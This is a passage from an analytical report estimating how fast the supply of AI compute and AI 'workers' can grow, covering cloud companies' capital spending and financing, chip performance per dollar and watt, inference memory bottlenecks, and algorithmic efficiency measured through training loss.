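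Controls on parts can reduce production as well as redirect it. Huawei relied on imported HBM and on logic dies from TSMC until the rules tightened. But Huawei's chips made up only about 4% of the computing capacity sold in the first nine months of 2025, so even a complete stop in their production would have delayed the growth of the world's computing capacity by less than two months. When memory and packaging are scarce, other companies can also use whatever Huawei cannot buy. The controls can therefore almost be left out of a model of the world economy, although they would be a serious limit in a model of the Chinese economy.

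### Who pays

Most of the money comes from a few large cloud companies. Until recently they could pay for their data centres out of operating cash flow, the cash their businesses bring in before any investment. In June 2026, Epoch AI calculated that capital spending at Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle was growing about 70% a year, while their operating cash flow was growing 23%. If both trends continued, spending would overtake cash flow around the third quarter of 2026.

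Ehsan (2026) reports in *Big Tech Now Spends More on AI Than It Brings In* that the five companies spent $556.9 billion from January to September, while their operations brought in $542.9 billion. This was the first such shortfall in data going back to 2011. Fitzgerald's figures, which leave out Oracle and cover twelve months, still show $62 billion left over, 70% less than a year earlier. The companies have cut share buybacks by 83% and begun to raise money from outside. Alphabet sold about $12 billion of shares and $29 billion of debt, and Microsoft issued its first dollar bonds since 2017.

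This probably can't last. If both trends continued, the gap would grow to about $370 billion in a year and more than $1 trillion in two. 王 (2026) reports in *五家科技巨头财报出炉，三家自由现金流为负* that the credit-rating agency S&P expects the largest cloud companies to have negative free cash flow in 2026 and 2027 and to recover only by 2029. Shareholders are already uneasy. Alphabet's shares fell more than 12% in a day after its October results, and Meta's fell 7%. Phillips (2026) concludes in *Meta joins Big Tech's negative free cash flow club* that the boom now depends on investors' willingness to keep funding it. Some in the industry agree. After a panel with executives from three smaller cloud companies, The Information described capital as the primary bottleneck.

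The companies have also promised to spend much more. Google has $924 billion of future purchase commitments, and the investment firm PIMCO counts $822 billion of future leases that do not yet appear on the large cloud companies' balance sheets. These contracts make a sudden stop in spending less likely in the short run, because the companies have to pay anyway, but they make the eventual correction worse if demand falls short.

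But customers are buying the capacity. Google Cloud's revenue grew 103% in a year, and Microsoft has $677 billion of signed contracts that it has not yet booked as revenue. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) found in June that demand for tokens appeared to be growing much faster than the supply of inference capacity. All five companies remain profitable, since accounting rules spread the cost of a data centre over its lifetime. Cutting buybacks and borrowing more are normal ways to pay for fast growth.

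Lenders have been willing to finance infrastructure that costs far more than an AI developer earns in a year. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) describes how Anthropic announced $50 billion of infrastructure in November 2025, when its annualised revenue was less than $9 billion. Investors provided nearly all of the money as debt. About $34.5 billion of it pays for TPUs, which a separate company buys and leases to Anthropic for five years. If Anthropic stops paying, Broadcom covers most of the losses on $30 billion. The other $4.5 billion lacks this protection and carries 8.5% interest, compared with 5.75% for most of the protected debt. Epoch AI concludes that financing is unlikely to limit frontier AI computing in the near term.

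That conclusion seems right for 2027, but Broadcom would have to pay if Anthropic's business failed, just when orders for Broadcom's chips would be falling. Each such promise is worth less as Broadcom makes more of them, and it plans to make many. With the investment firms Apollo and Blackstone, it wants to enable more than 20 gigawatts for OpenAI and Anthropic by the end of 2028, according to CRN's *Broadcom Q3 Results*. At $35 billion per gigawatt, the price of the first deal, the chips alone would cost $700 billion. Lenders' willingness to finance this will depend on the AI developers' revenue. Anthropic's had passed $47 billion a year by May 2026, five times the level five months earlier.

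Most spending forecasts fall between a crash and unlimited growth. The four largest spenders plan to invest $720–740 billion in 2026 and have announced increases for 2027. Fitzgerald thinks a total of $1 trillion is likely that year. Vanguard's *Hyperscaler capital expenditures (actual and consensus)* shows spending of $777 billion in 2026 and about $1.1 trillion in 2027, followed by a plateau until 2030. Past forecasts have been too low. The Next Web (2026) reports that Wall Street's estimate for 2026 rose from about $485 billion in January to $730 billion in July.

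If spending stopped growing, computing capacity would still grow, but more slowly. If a dollar keeps buying 1.5x as much computing each year, as in 2025, sales of computing capacity would still grow 1.5x a year. Starting from the stock in the earlier example, total capacity would rise by 90% in the first year and 71% in the second. If the cloud companies instead increased spending by 23%, in line with their cash flow, sales would grow about 1.85x. If money ran short, Nvidia and Broadcom could cut their prices substantially before selling chips at a loss.

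The investment is still small compared with that in the growth model. In Erdil and Besiroglu's model, 14% of output goes into AI workers at a saving rate of 0.2. In the first quarter of 2026, AI data centres and their equipment made up 1.4% of the American economy, twice the share before the boom. At 70% growth a year, spending would take between four and five years to reach 14%, and the profits of five companies would stop being enough to fund it long before then.

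## Better chips

A dollar spent on AI chips at the end of 2025 bought about two and a half times as much computing capacity as one spent at the start of 2023. Better chips therefore let the AI labour force grow even if spending doesn't. How much it grows is harder to estimate, because a new chip can be slightly better than an old one at arithmetic but many times better at running AI agents.

### What makes a chip faster

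Chips calculate with transistors, which are tiny electrical switches. For decades, manufacturers shrank them so steadily that the number on a chip doubled about every two years (Moore's law). Smaller transistors also used proportionately less power, so engineers could run them faster without overheating the chip. This power benefit, called Dennard scaling, ended in the mid-2000s, and ordinary processors improved more slowly as a result. Peake's *AI Chip Architectures* reports that the speed of a single thread (one sequence of instructions) grew 52% a year in the 1980s but only 3% a year by 2018.

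AI chips have improved much faster, partly because they are specialised. An ordinary processor can run any program, but it uses much of its energy to handle instructions. Language models mostly multiply large tables of numbers, and a chip built for this can devote most of its transistors to multiplication. Google's first TPU ran neural networks 29 times as fast as an ordinary processor and was 80 times as energy-efficient. *AWS Challenger* (Chen, Shan and Gao, 2026) describes how Nvidia has kept adding specialised circuits since 2017, first for multiplying tables of numbers, later for moving blocks of data and holding intermediate sums.

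Less precise numbers also make chips faster, because a number with fewer bits needs smaller circuits and less memory. Halving the number of bits generally doubles the operations per second, according to *Hardware*, a guide from Baseten, a company that runs AI models for customers. Epoch AI's *Trends in machine learning hardware* found that 16-bit arithmetic on specialised circuits is about 10 times as fast as ordinary 32-bit arithmetic. By Baseten's rule, the shorter numbers account for a factor of 2 and the circuits for the remaining factor of about 5. Very short numbers can make a model less accurate. One remedy, explained in SemiAnalysis' *AI Inference Glossary*, is to give each small group of numbers its own scale factor.

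A chip also has to move numbers from memory to the circuits that multiply them. Historically, arithmetic speed doubled every 2.3 years but memory speed only every 4.1 years. At those rates, arithmetic becomes 20 times faster in a decade and memory about 5 times faster. The largest models don't fit on one chip, so the chips that share a model also have to exchange results for every token they produce. Nvidia's GB300 NVL72, a rack of its newest chips from 2025, connects 72 of them with fast links, while its ordinary servers connect eight.

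### When money, factories or power run short

A company with a fixed budget gets the most AI workers from the chip with the best performance per dollar. If its grid connection is the limit, the best chip is the one with the highest performance per watt. Performance per chip is a poor guide to both measures, since a chipmaker can always make a more powerful chip by making a bigger one. Even when factories are the bottleneck, performance per logic die is a better measure, or performance per stack of memory if memory is scarcer.

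These measures can change at quite different rates. In Epoch AI's January sales data, capacity per chip grew 2.2x in 2025, while capacity per dollar grew 1.5x and capacity per watt grew 1.4x.

OpenAI's own chip, Jalapeño, draws 700 watts, half as much as a GB300. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI’s 700W Jalapeño ASIC outpaces 1,400W Nvidia flagship GPU* reports OpenAI's claim that the chip delivers up to 1.9 times the GB300's throughput per kilowatt, or about the same throughput per chip. If the claim is right, switching to Jalapeño could nearly double the number of AI workers a company can run on a limited supply of electricity, but it wouldn't help a company limited by the number of chips it can get.

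*What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (Cottier and Bye, 2026) describes how Huawei draws on China's abundant energy while export controls hold back the performance and efficiency of its chips. Energy can make up for inefficient chips, but not for Huawei's shortage of them. *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?* (Somala and Bye, 2026) multiplies performance per chip by the number of chips and projects that Huawei will produce roughly 25 times less computing capacity than Nvidia.

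### Performance per dollar since 2023

Epoch AI estimates that the average dollar spent on chips bought 49% more performance each year from 2023 to 2025, with a 90% interval from 36% to 66%. For each quarter, it divided the total rated performance of all units sold of 24 kinds of chip by what buyers paid, adjusted for inflation, so the best-selling chips count the most.

At 49% annual growth in computing power per dollar, the price of computing halves every 1.7 years. Erdil and Besiroglu cited a halving time of 2.5 years. A tenfold fall in price, enough to offset the higher estimate of the brain's computing power, would take a little under six years at the faster rate and more than eight at the slower one.

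Performance per dollar grew only 6% a year until mid-2024, then roughly doubled every year as buyers switched to Nvidia's Blackwell generation. Two Blackwell chips, the GB200 and GB300, went from no sales in the third quarter of 2024 to 79% of all spending at the end of 2025. The 12 quarters therefore contain only one change of generation. Epoch AI calculated its interval by resampling those quarters, but one change isn't enough to estimate how large the next will be, so the true uncertainty is probably greater. By the end of 2025, the average dollar already bought as much performance as a dollar spent on GB300s, so moving the rest of the spending to that chip would have gained nothing.

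A longer comparison gives the same rate. Adjusted for inflation, the GB300 costs about 5.5 times as much as Nvidia's P100 did at its launch in 2016, and it has about 200 times the performance. Performance per dollar therefore rose 37-fold, or 49% a year over nine years.

These figures depend on how we count operations of different precision. Epoch AI counts bit-operations, so doing twice as many operations on numbers half as long doesn't raise a chip's measured performance. In plain operations, the GB300's four-bit speed is about 800 times the P100's 16-bit speed, compared with 200 times in bit-operations. But counting bit-operations still favors the GB300 over other recent chips, because it is three times as fast with four-bit numbers as with eight-bit ones, while the usual ratio is two. If we rate it by its eight-bit speed instead, it offers 12% less performance per dollar than the older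 GB200, and the overall trend since 2023 falls from 49% to about 40% a year.

The same choice helps explain why Epoch AI finds that chips bought in 2025 were 91% better per dollar than those bought in 2024, whereas its January sales data suggested around 50%. The later study also uses a higher 2024 price for the H100, $28,000. Together, the two changes account for most of the difference.

### Margins and in-house chips

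Google's TPU v6e offers about 2.5 times as much rated performance per dollar as Nvidia's GB300, but much of that gap comes from Nvidia's profit margin rather than from engineering. Epoch AI uses the price that each chip's main owner pays. For Nvidia's chips, this price includes Nvidia's profit. Google and Amazon design chips for their own data centres and pay only their manufacturing partners, whose margins are usually lower. If Nvidia halved its prices, the measured performance per dollar of its chips would double without any change in the chips.

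The advantage is smaller in tests with a real model. *The Iron(wood) Throne* (Shan, Ibarra and Quilici, 2026) reports that Google's newer TPU v7 delivered up to 50% more performance per dollar than Nvidia's B200 and B300. Google now also sells TPUs to outside customers, who pay Google's margin, so the comparison should eventually become fairer.

So far, in-house chips have had little effect on the average. The TPU v6e and Amazon's Trainium2 made up about 5% of spending in the last quarter of 2025, and leaving them out would lower that quarter's average by 6%. A large shift towards in-house chips would raise the average more, but avoiding a seller's margin is a one-time gain.

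Profit margins also make the price of an AI worker higher than its cost to the economy. The part of the price that goes to Nvidia's shareholders uses no silicon or electricity, and they can invest it elsewhere. In Erdil and Besiroglu's growth model, c should therefore be the cost of the resources used, which is lower than what a cloud company pays.

### Why rated speed can mislead

All of these figures use the maximum speed on a chip's data sheet. How close a chip comes to that speed depends on the task. A language model can process its input all at once, but it then writes its answer one token at a time. Writing the answer takes much less arithmetic per unit of data fetched from memory than processing the input does.

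Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) works through an example with Kimi K2.6, an openly available model, on a rack of 72 GB200 chips. The model's trillion numbers take up 500 gigabytes at four bits each. The rack can read 576 terabytes a second from memory, so one pass through the whole model takes 0.87 milliseconds, however fast the chips do arithmetic. Each pass produces one token for every user, so the rack is more efficient when it serves many users at once.

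Suppose 100 users each send 8,000 tokens and get 1,000 back. In theory, the arithmetic takes 0.15 seconds and the memory transfers take 0.92. The two can overlap, so the whole job takes 0.92 seconds. Doubling memory speed would halve that time, but doubling arithmetic speed would not change it. With 2,000 users, the arithmetic takes 3 seconds and the memory transfers take 1.9, so faster arithmetic would help. Epoch AI compared its theory with 111 test runs of a closely related model and found that real systems reach about 65% of their rated arithmetic speed but only 30% of their rated memory speed. Memory is therefore the bottleneck more often than the theory suggests.

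Memory size also limits how many requests a chip can handle at once. An H100 has 80 gigabytes, so a server with eight of them has 640, and Kimi K2.6 leaves 140 free. A request with 128,000 tokens of context, which is typical of long agentic tasks, needs another 4.5 gigabytes for intermediate results. The server therefore has room for 31 such requests, or about 4 per chip. A GB300 rack has 20.7 terabytes and room for about 4,500, or 63 per chip. A GB300 thus has room for as many of these requests as 16 H100s, although it does only 2.5 times as many eight-bit operations per second as one H100.

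The number of AI workers a chip can run also depends on how fast each has to be. Nexithon Technologies' *Inference Benchmarks Are Incomparable. Goodput Is the Fix* (2026) reports tests of Nvidia's next generation, Vera Rubin. With five requests at a time, the system generated 804 tokens a second, or 161 for each request. With 1,536 requests, it generated 48,929 tokens a second, but only 32 for each. The same kind of hardware can do 61 times as much work if every worker may be five times slower. That suits agents that work overnight but not a chatbot, especially since one request in ten waited more than nine seconds for its first token.

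### An index for agentic work

Epoch AI's Inference Performance Index compares chips by memory and communication between chips as well as arithmetic. *Changing how we measure AI chip inference performance* (Li, 2026) describes the index, which models each chip's capacity on a fixed workload and expresses it in GB300-equivalents.

On the agentic workloads in the index, a GB300 has about 25 times the capacity of an H100. Part of the advantage comes from the fast links between the 72 chips in a rack, as Nexithon Technologies also reports. Epoch AI estimates that a GB300 in such a rack does about 1.9 times as much work as a B300 in a group of eight, although both use the same silicon.

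The table combines these estimates with the chips' prices and power. A GB300 has two logic dies, draws twice as much power as an H100 and costs about 1.6 times as much.

| GB300 compared with an H100 | Per chip | Per logic die | Per watt | Per dollar |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eight-bit operations | 2.5x | 1.25x | 1.25x | 1.5x |
| Bit-operations, at the best precision | 3.8x | 1.9x | 1.9x | 2.3x |
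| Agentic work, Epoch AI's estimate | 25x | 12.5x | 12.5x | 15x |

The choice of row matters far more than any uncertainty about chip prices. In the growth model, the growth rate rises by about a third if AI workers become 1.5 times cheaper, and almost sevenfold if they become 15 times cheaper.

Measurements on real hardware suggest that 25x is realistic. The testing firm Artificial Analysis replays the work of real coding agents and counts how many agents a system can support per megawatt at a set speed. NVIDIA reports that its GB300 rack supports up to 20 times as many as its previous generation. The research firm SemiAnalysis compared the GB300 with the H100 and measured gains per chip of up to 65x when both used eight-bit numbers, and up to 100x when the GB300 used four-bit numbers. These figures are the best results across many settings.

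### How much the workload matters

Li's *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* combines the index with chip sales and finds that the world's agentic capacity grew 4.6x, against 2.6x for eight-bit computing capacity. A simple calculation shows where the difference could come from and why it may not last.

At the end of 2025, the GB200 and GB300 made up about 40% of the world's rated AI computing capacity. If these chips do ten times as much agentic work per operation as all others (the ratio of 25x to 2.5x), then 60 units of old capacity and 40 of new can do 60 + 400 = 460 units of agentic work. If total capacity then grows 2.6x, to 260 units, and every added chip is of the new kind, agentic capacity becomes 60 + 2,000 = 2,060 units, or 4.5x as much.

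That is close to Li's figure, though the calculation is much cruder than the index and not every chip sold in 2026 was of the new kind. If this continued for another year, agentic capacity would grow only 3.0x, and the year after that 2.7x, because the old chips would already have lost most of their share. Growth could stay at 4.6x only if later generations of chips again improved by much more than their rated speed did.

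Estimated growth is lower for other workloads. In May 2026, Epoch AI estimated that capacity to run Kimi K2.6 was growing 3.4x a year, for both short and long requests. Its estimate for growth in computing capacity was the same at the time, so better memory and links added nothing to the trend. One reason is that the Kimi K2.6 estimate treated all chips as parts of 72-chip racks, which leaves out the gain from replacing eight-chip groups with those racks.

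In the same estimate, memory speed was growing 4.1x a year, 1.2 times the growth factor for arithmetic. If that ratio still holds, the current 2.6x annual growth in computing capacity means that capacity for work that depends only on memory speed is growing about 3.1x a year. The AI labour force would then double 1.4 times a year on work limited by arithmetic, 1.6 times on work limited by memory speed, and 2.2 times on the agentic work in Li's index.

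The level of capacity varies even more than its growth. Epoch AI estimated that the world's GB200s and GB300s could generate 20 billion tokens a second if each request had 8,000 tokens of input, but only 500 million if it had 128,000. Tests with fixed input lengths may also misrepresent how agents use chips. SemiAnalysis argues that real agents reuse much of their earlier context, call tools and start helper agents in bursts, so it tests chips by replaying recorded coding sessions.

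Reusing text that a system has already processed can raise output as much as a new generation of chips. In a test that Nexithon Technologies describes, the storage company WEKA and the cloud company Nebius ran 512 coding sessions on one server with eight B300s. The server wrote 3.7 times as many tokens per chip-hour when it could keep old context on shared storage as when it relied on the chips' own memory. Without the storage, 60% of the reading work went into text it had already processed. WEKA has an interest in this result, but it is still a reason not to attribute every gain in output to the chips.

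The best available figure for counting AI agents over the past year is 4.6x, but it is a poor basis for a forecast. A figure of 2.6x is safer for the years after Blackwell has replaced most older chips.

### How far chips can improve

Some of the past improvements can't continue for long. Chips have gone from using 32-bit numbers to 4-bit ones, and only two more halvings are possible. Even if models worked with 1-bit numbers, which is doubtful for most of them, this would multiply the number of operations by 4 at most. Specialisation has a similar limit, since a chip that already uses most of its area for multiplication has little other area left to convert. Designers could go further by building a chip for a single model, but it might be useless once a better model came out.

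Expanding groups beyond 72 linked chips will probably help less than expanding them from eight to 72 did. That expansion gave each chip access to enough shared memory for very large models and thousands of long requests. Once those models and requests fit comfortably in memory, linking more chips mainly adds cost.

Manufacturers can still shrink transistors, but more slowly and at greater expense than before. The table shows how much Nvidia has relied on other methods. Per logic die, the GB300 does only 25% more eight-bit arithmetic than the H100, which came out about three years earlier. TSMC makes both chips with versions of the same process, so a newer process should bring a larger gain. Still, most of the 2.5x gain per chip came from using twice as much silicon and power, which doesn't help when factory capacity or electricity is the limit.

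Physics sets a final limit on performance per watt. Erasing one bit of information at room temperature releases at least 2.9 × 10^-21 joules of heat, a minimum that the physicist Rolf Landauer derived in 1961. A GB300 at full speed uses about 9 × 10^-14 joules for each four-bit operation, roughly 30 million times as much. An operation erases more than one bit, so the real room for improvement is smaller, but it is still enormous. (Computers that never erase information could in principle go below the limit, but nobody has built a practical one.)

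Ordinary chips will stop improving long before they reach Landauer's limit. A transistor needs far more energy than that minimum to switch reliably, and moving a number across a chip or from memory often takes more energy than multiplying it. Nobody knows exactly where chips will stop improving. At the recent rate of 1.4x a year, a thousandfold improvement in performance per watt would take about 20 years, so other bottlenecks are likely to matter sooner. If efficiency stalled, doubling the AI labour force would take twice as much electricity, unless better algorithms got more work out of each operation.

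## Better algorithms

Better algorithms get more out of existing chips when a developer creates a model or when the model runs. Training efficiency is higher when a developer needs less compute to create a model of a given capability. Inference efficiency is how much work of a given quality the finished model does per unit of compute. Only inference efficiency appears directly in the workforce identity, as work done per operation, but most careful measurements are of training efficiency.

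### How training efficiency adds workers

Suppose that training a model takes 10^25 operations, and a new method produces an equally good model with a third as many. The developer can save the difference, or it can use the full 10^25 operations to train a better model that would have taken 3 × 10^25 with the old method. The new method has tripled the developer's effective compute without adding any chips. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* depicts this as a shift of the whole curve that relates training compute to capability.

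A better model adds AI workers for tasks that AI could not do before. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) therefore models capability and efficiency separately. Capability is the share of research tasks that AI can do at all, and efficiency is the output per unit of inference compute on those tasks. Tadepalli compares gains in efficiency to population growth.

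More efficient training also lets a company move chips from training to running AI workers. If a company uses 30% of its chips for training and 50% for running models, tripling training efficiency frees 20% of its chips. Using those chips to run models increases the number of AI workers only 1.4 times.

A model that takes less compute to train can also be smaller, so it takes less compute to run. Training takes about six operations per parameter (a number inside the model) for each token of training text, and running the model takes about two per parameter for each token. To get the best model for a given amount of training compute, developers increase parameters and training text together, each roughly in proportion to the square root of compute. A threefold saving in training compute then allows a model √3, or about 1.7, times smaller, which needs 1.7 times less compute to produce each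 token. This only holds for methods that save parameters and text in equal proportion.

### Architecture, data and training methods

Nearly all language models now use the Transformer, an architecture from 2017 that processes the words of a text in parallel rather than one by one, as earlier networks did. MIT's computer science laboratory, CSAIL, reports an estimate that the switch was worth almost two years of ordinary algorithmic progress.

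Better data saves compute because a model learns little from duplicated pages and spam. Better training methods include new optimisers, the rules for adjusting the model's parameters at each training step.

Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, compared the contributions of better data and better model recipes (architecture and training method). They chose one public recipe and one public text collection for each year from 2019 to 2025, and trained small models on combinations of the two. At 10^19 operations per model, better data reduced the compute needed for a given benchmark score by 12x, and better recipes reduced it by 3.7x. The two gains were mostly independent, so together they multiply to 44x in six years, or 1.9x a year.

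The 2019 collection contained about 9 billion tokens from web pages that Reddit users had linked to and upvoted. By 2025, public collections covered far more of the internet, and their makers trained separate models to pick out the most useful text.

Patel and Han doubt that data matters as much for large models, which have capacity to spare for mediocre text. They also think their experiment undervalues research on architecture, because much of that research makes huge training runs possible. Without it, training might become unstable or run out of memory. A test at 10^19 operations, a million times fewer than 10^25, can't show that benefit.

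### Progress at a fixed loss

The longest record of training efficiency uses loss, or log-perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. Loss is calculated by taking the negative natural logarithm of the probability that the model gave to each token that actually came next, then averaging the results (Raschka, 2026, *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*). A model that always gives the right token a probability of 50% has a loss of 0.69, while one that always gives it 25% has a loss of 1.39.

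Epoch AI's *Algorithmic progress in language models* summarises a 2024 study by Ho and colleagues, who compared 231 language models by loss, date and training compute. They fitted a formula in which each parameter and each token of training text counts for more every year. The compute needed to reach a fixed loss halved about every eight months, a gain of 2.8x a year, usually rounded to 3x. Their 95% interval for the halving time, 5 to 14 months, corresponds to gains between 1.8x and 5.3x a year.

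A simpler measurement gives a similar rate. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) reports that algorithmic progress cut the time needed to train a model to the loss of GPT-2 (2019) by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026. That is about 2.5x a year. Training time is a looser measure of algorithmic progress than the number of operations, because it also falls when programmers keep the chips busier.

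### Gains that depend on scale

The formula in the 2024 study assumes that an innovation saves the same proportion of compute in a small training run as in a large one. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tested this by training small models with and without the main innovations of 2012 to 2023. The 2024 study had estimated the total gain over those years at 22,000x. In the experiments, the innovations accounted for less than 10x, or at most 1.2x a year. Patel and Han's small models also improved by 1.2x a year from better recipes alone.

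Most of the missing progress seems to come from the Transformer. Gundlach and colleagues trained Transformers and the older networks at a range of sizes and found that the Transformer's advantage grows with training compute. By extrapolating to the largest training runs, they could explain a gain of 6,930x, most of it from the Transformer. Nobody has trained one of the older networks at that scale, so the figure depends heavily on the extrapolation. *Measuring the dark energy of AI progress* describes the same result more generally: new algorithms have larger effects as training compute grows.

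*Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (Davidson, 2026) uses invented numbers to show why this matters. In its example, a method saves 1.1x at 10^20 operations and 4x at 10^25. If the saving rises smoothly in between, it is about 1.8x at 10^22. A developer that adopts the method at 10^22 operations and then scales up to 10^25 will measure a 4x gain, or two doublings, but slightly more than one of those doublings came from the larger training run.

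If companies stopped adding chips, their training runs would eventually stop growing too. The companies would keep the gains they already had at their current scale, but new methods would no longer become more valuable after discovery. A forecast that extends the historical rate of 3x a year would then be too optimistic, because training runs grew enormously over the years that rate covers.

The size of the error depends on how often one measures efficiency. In another of Davidson's examples, a company trains a model with 10^25 operations one year and 3 × 10^25 the next. The old algorithms would have needed 10^26 operations to match the new model, so efficiency seems to have risen 3.3x. But with only 10^25 operations, the new algorithms would produce a model that the old ones could match with 2.5 × 10^25, a gain of 2.5x. Davidson guesses that AI companies compare their algorithms every few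 months, during which compute grows little, so their internal estimates should be nearly right. That is plausible, but the same reasoning doesn't apply to the public estimate, which covers eleven years.

Small experiments can also lead to the opposite error, by missing most of what an algorithm contributes at the frontier. But some small-scale discoveries do carry over. The Muon optimiser came out of a contest to train a small model as fast as possible, and developers have since used it for models as large as Kimi K2.

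### The fall in loss in 2026

Until recently, outsiders had little evidence about training at the leading companies. In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist published the loss of the company's models since GPT-3.5 in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) and argued that all developers should publish theirs. OpenAI tested each base model, before further training, on the same unseen code from its own software. According to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026), the loss was about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, 0.91 for GPT-4, and 0.76 for a model that began to produce groundbreaking results in mathematics. The geometric average of the probability given to the right token therefore rose from 37% to 40% and then 47%.

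*Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026) fits two straight lines to the data. Loss fell by 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year afterwards, about seven times faster. A drop from 0.91 to 0.76 would take almost seven years at the old rate but takes about one at the new rate. The ratio depends on the fit, and METR's range is four to ten, according to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026).

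This doesn't mean that algorithms improved seven times faster, because loss falls when effective compute rises, and effective compute can rise through better algorithms or larger training runs. To convert loss into effective compute, researchers usually assume that loss is proportional to compute to the power −b, where b is a small number that depends on the text. A fall in loss from 0.91 to 0.76 takes 6 times as much effective compute if b is 0.1, 37 times as much if b is 0.05, and about 400 times as much if b is 0.03.

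Even with b known, one would have to divide the growth in effective compute by the growth in physical training compute to find the contribution of algorithms. If effective compute rose 37x and OpenAI used ten times as many operations, algorithms contributed 3.7x. OpenAI's chart shows dates but not operations. Raschka would like to see the same chart with training compute on the horizontal axis, which is what one would need to separate algorithmic gains from added compute.

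If the measurements are sound, effective compute at OpenAI grew faster in 2026 than before. Under a power law, steady growth in effective compute makes loss fall more and more slowly, so loss can fall faster only if compute grows faster, algorithms improve faster, or both.

The acceleration may partly reflect a backlog of improvements being applied at once. In *gw's Shortform*, a post on the forum LessWrong, gw (2026) points out that OpenAI had failed to scale up its training runs for two years. Its president, Greg Brockman, then described a model from around March 2026 as two years of research coming to fruition at once. If the company fixed its training problems, applied two years of improvements and caught up on compute, loss would drop sharply even if the pace of research stayed the same. Loss should then fall more slowly once the backlog is used up.

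OpenAI's earlier results fit this account. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, notes that the loss changed little in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2. The exception was GPT-4.5, an unusually large model whose loss was about the same as that of the later GPT-5.5. More compute can evidently lower the loss as much as later improvements do.

Mowshowitz also mentions doubts about the measurement. The test set is small, and the chart may not correct for the new way of dividing text into tokens that OpenAI introduced with GPT-4o in 2024. Longer tokens are harder to predict, so loss per token can rise even if the model is no worse. Without a correction, the chart would understate progress before 2026 and exaggerate the break. Adding more code to the training data also improves results on a test of code, whether or not the model gets better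 at anything else.

*Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), published in December, includes Anthropic's loss curve. Techkoll reports METR's view that Anthropic's loss also seems to have fallen faster in 2026, but that the change is less clear, partly because the loss had kept falling in earlier years. This makes a sudden industry-wide jump in algorithmic progress less likely, though the two companies use different test data.

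### Progress that loss misses

Loss measures only pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict text. Developers then use reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and training strengthens whatever led to success. Kaplan stresses that loss does not depend on this stage. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) gives the example of OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3, which had roughly equal losses but capability scores of 127 and 149.

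Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%* estimates how much progress is missed by measuring only loss, using reasoning models that anyone can download. Among models with the same loss, scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index rose 52% as fast as the best scores overall, with a 95% interval from 35% to 75%. So around half of the progress in these models would not show up in loss. The result may not apply to closed models.

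According to Techkoll, neither that index nor METR's own shows the early-2026 break seen in OpenAI's loss. METR suggests that models also differ in how well they use long answers, so benchmark scores and loss can improve at different times.

A reasoning model writes many tokens before answering, so a chip that produces a fixed number of tokens can run fewer AI workers. Reinforcement learning can therefore add tasks that AI can do while reducing the number of workers available for tasks it could already do, unless developers keep assigning those tasks to the model that writes fewer tokens.

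Estimates that include all kinds of training improvements are higher than 3x. *What's going on with AI progress and trends* (2025) guesses 4.5x a year overall and somewhat less than 3x for loss alone. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* finds rates between 16x and 60x a year. For each benchmark score, it takes the models that reached the score with less training compute than any earlier model and fits a line through them. Its overall figure relies partly on subjective weights.

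The MIRI estimate is narrower because it measures how fast the training compute needed to match a larger model's existing results falls. A small model can learn from a large model's answers, and its training compute then excludes the compute used to train the large model. A developer can also prepare a model for the kind of questions in a benchmark. The rate of catching up matters most to a company that wants to run many cheap AI workers on familiar tasks, but the 60x a year figure does not measure how fast the frontier advances.

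### Making models cheaper to run

The compute an AI worker uses on a task is the number of tokens it processes multiplied by the operations per token. In distillation, a developer trains a small model to imitate a large one. If a 40-billion-parameter model does the task as well as the 400-billion-parameter model it imitates, and in the same number of tokens, the same chips have enough arithmetic capacity for ten times as many workers. If the small model needs twice as many tokens, they have enough for five times as many. Small models trained this way often match the large model on some tasks and fall behind on others, so the gain applies only to the tasks they do equally well.

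Developers can also improve a small model by training it for longer than would be worthwhile if only training compute mattered. Patel and Han estimate that frontier models get up to 100 times as much training as would be best by that standard. The extra training reduces the compute needed to run a model of a given quality, but this gain in inference efficiency doesn't necessarily come from better algorithms.

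Sparse models use only some of their parameters at a time. In a mixture-of-experts model, a small network selects which parts of the model process each token. Kimi K2.6 uses about 32 billion of its trillion parameters per token, so it does roughly a thirtieth of the arithmetic it would do if it used them all. The true saving is smaller, because a model that used all its parameters could be equally good with fewer than a trillion. All the parameters still have to fit in memory.

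Quantisation stores a model's parameters with fewer bits. Going from 16 bits to 4 lets chips read the model from memory in a quarter of the time and also speeds up the arithmetic. Chip figures already include the gain from shorter numbers if we measure each chip at its fastest precision, so the gain counts as algorithmic progress only if we measure chips in bit-operations instead. Counting a fourfold gain in both places would make it look sixteenfold.

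Caching reuses the results for text that the model has already processed, as in the WEKA test. It helps coding agents a great deal because they keep returning to the same files, but a translator who works with new text all day would gain almost nothing from it.

The gains from these techniques don't simply multiply. A small distilled model has less spare capacity, so it may lose more accuracy from quantisation, and caching saves compute on reading input but not on writing output.

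### What falling prices measure

Outsiders can see what a company charges, but not how many operations it uses for a task. In 2025, Epoch AI found that the price of reaching a fixed benchmark score was falling by a factor of 9 to 900 a year, depending on the benchmark and the score.

These price falls have several causes. Suppose the price of a task falls 12x in a year, while chips become 1.5x cheaper for the same performance and the seller cuts its profit margin from 75% of the price to 50%. The lower margin halves the price at a given cost, so the remaining factor of 12 / (1.5 × 2) = 4 comes from using less compute per task.

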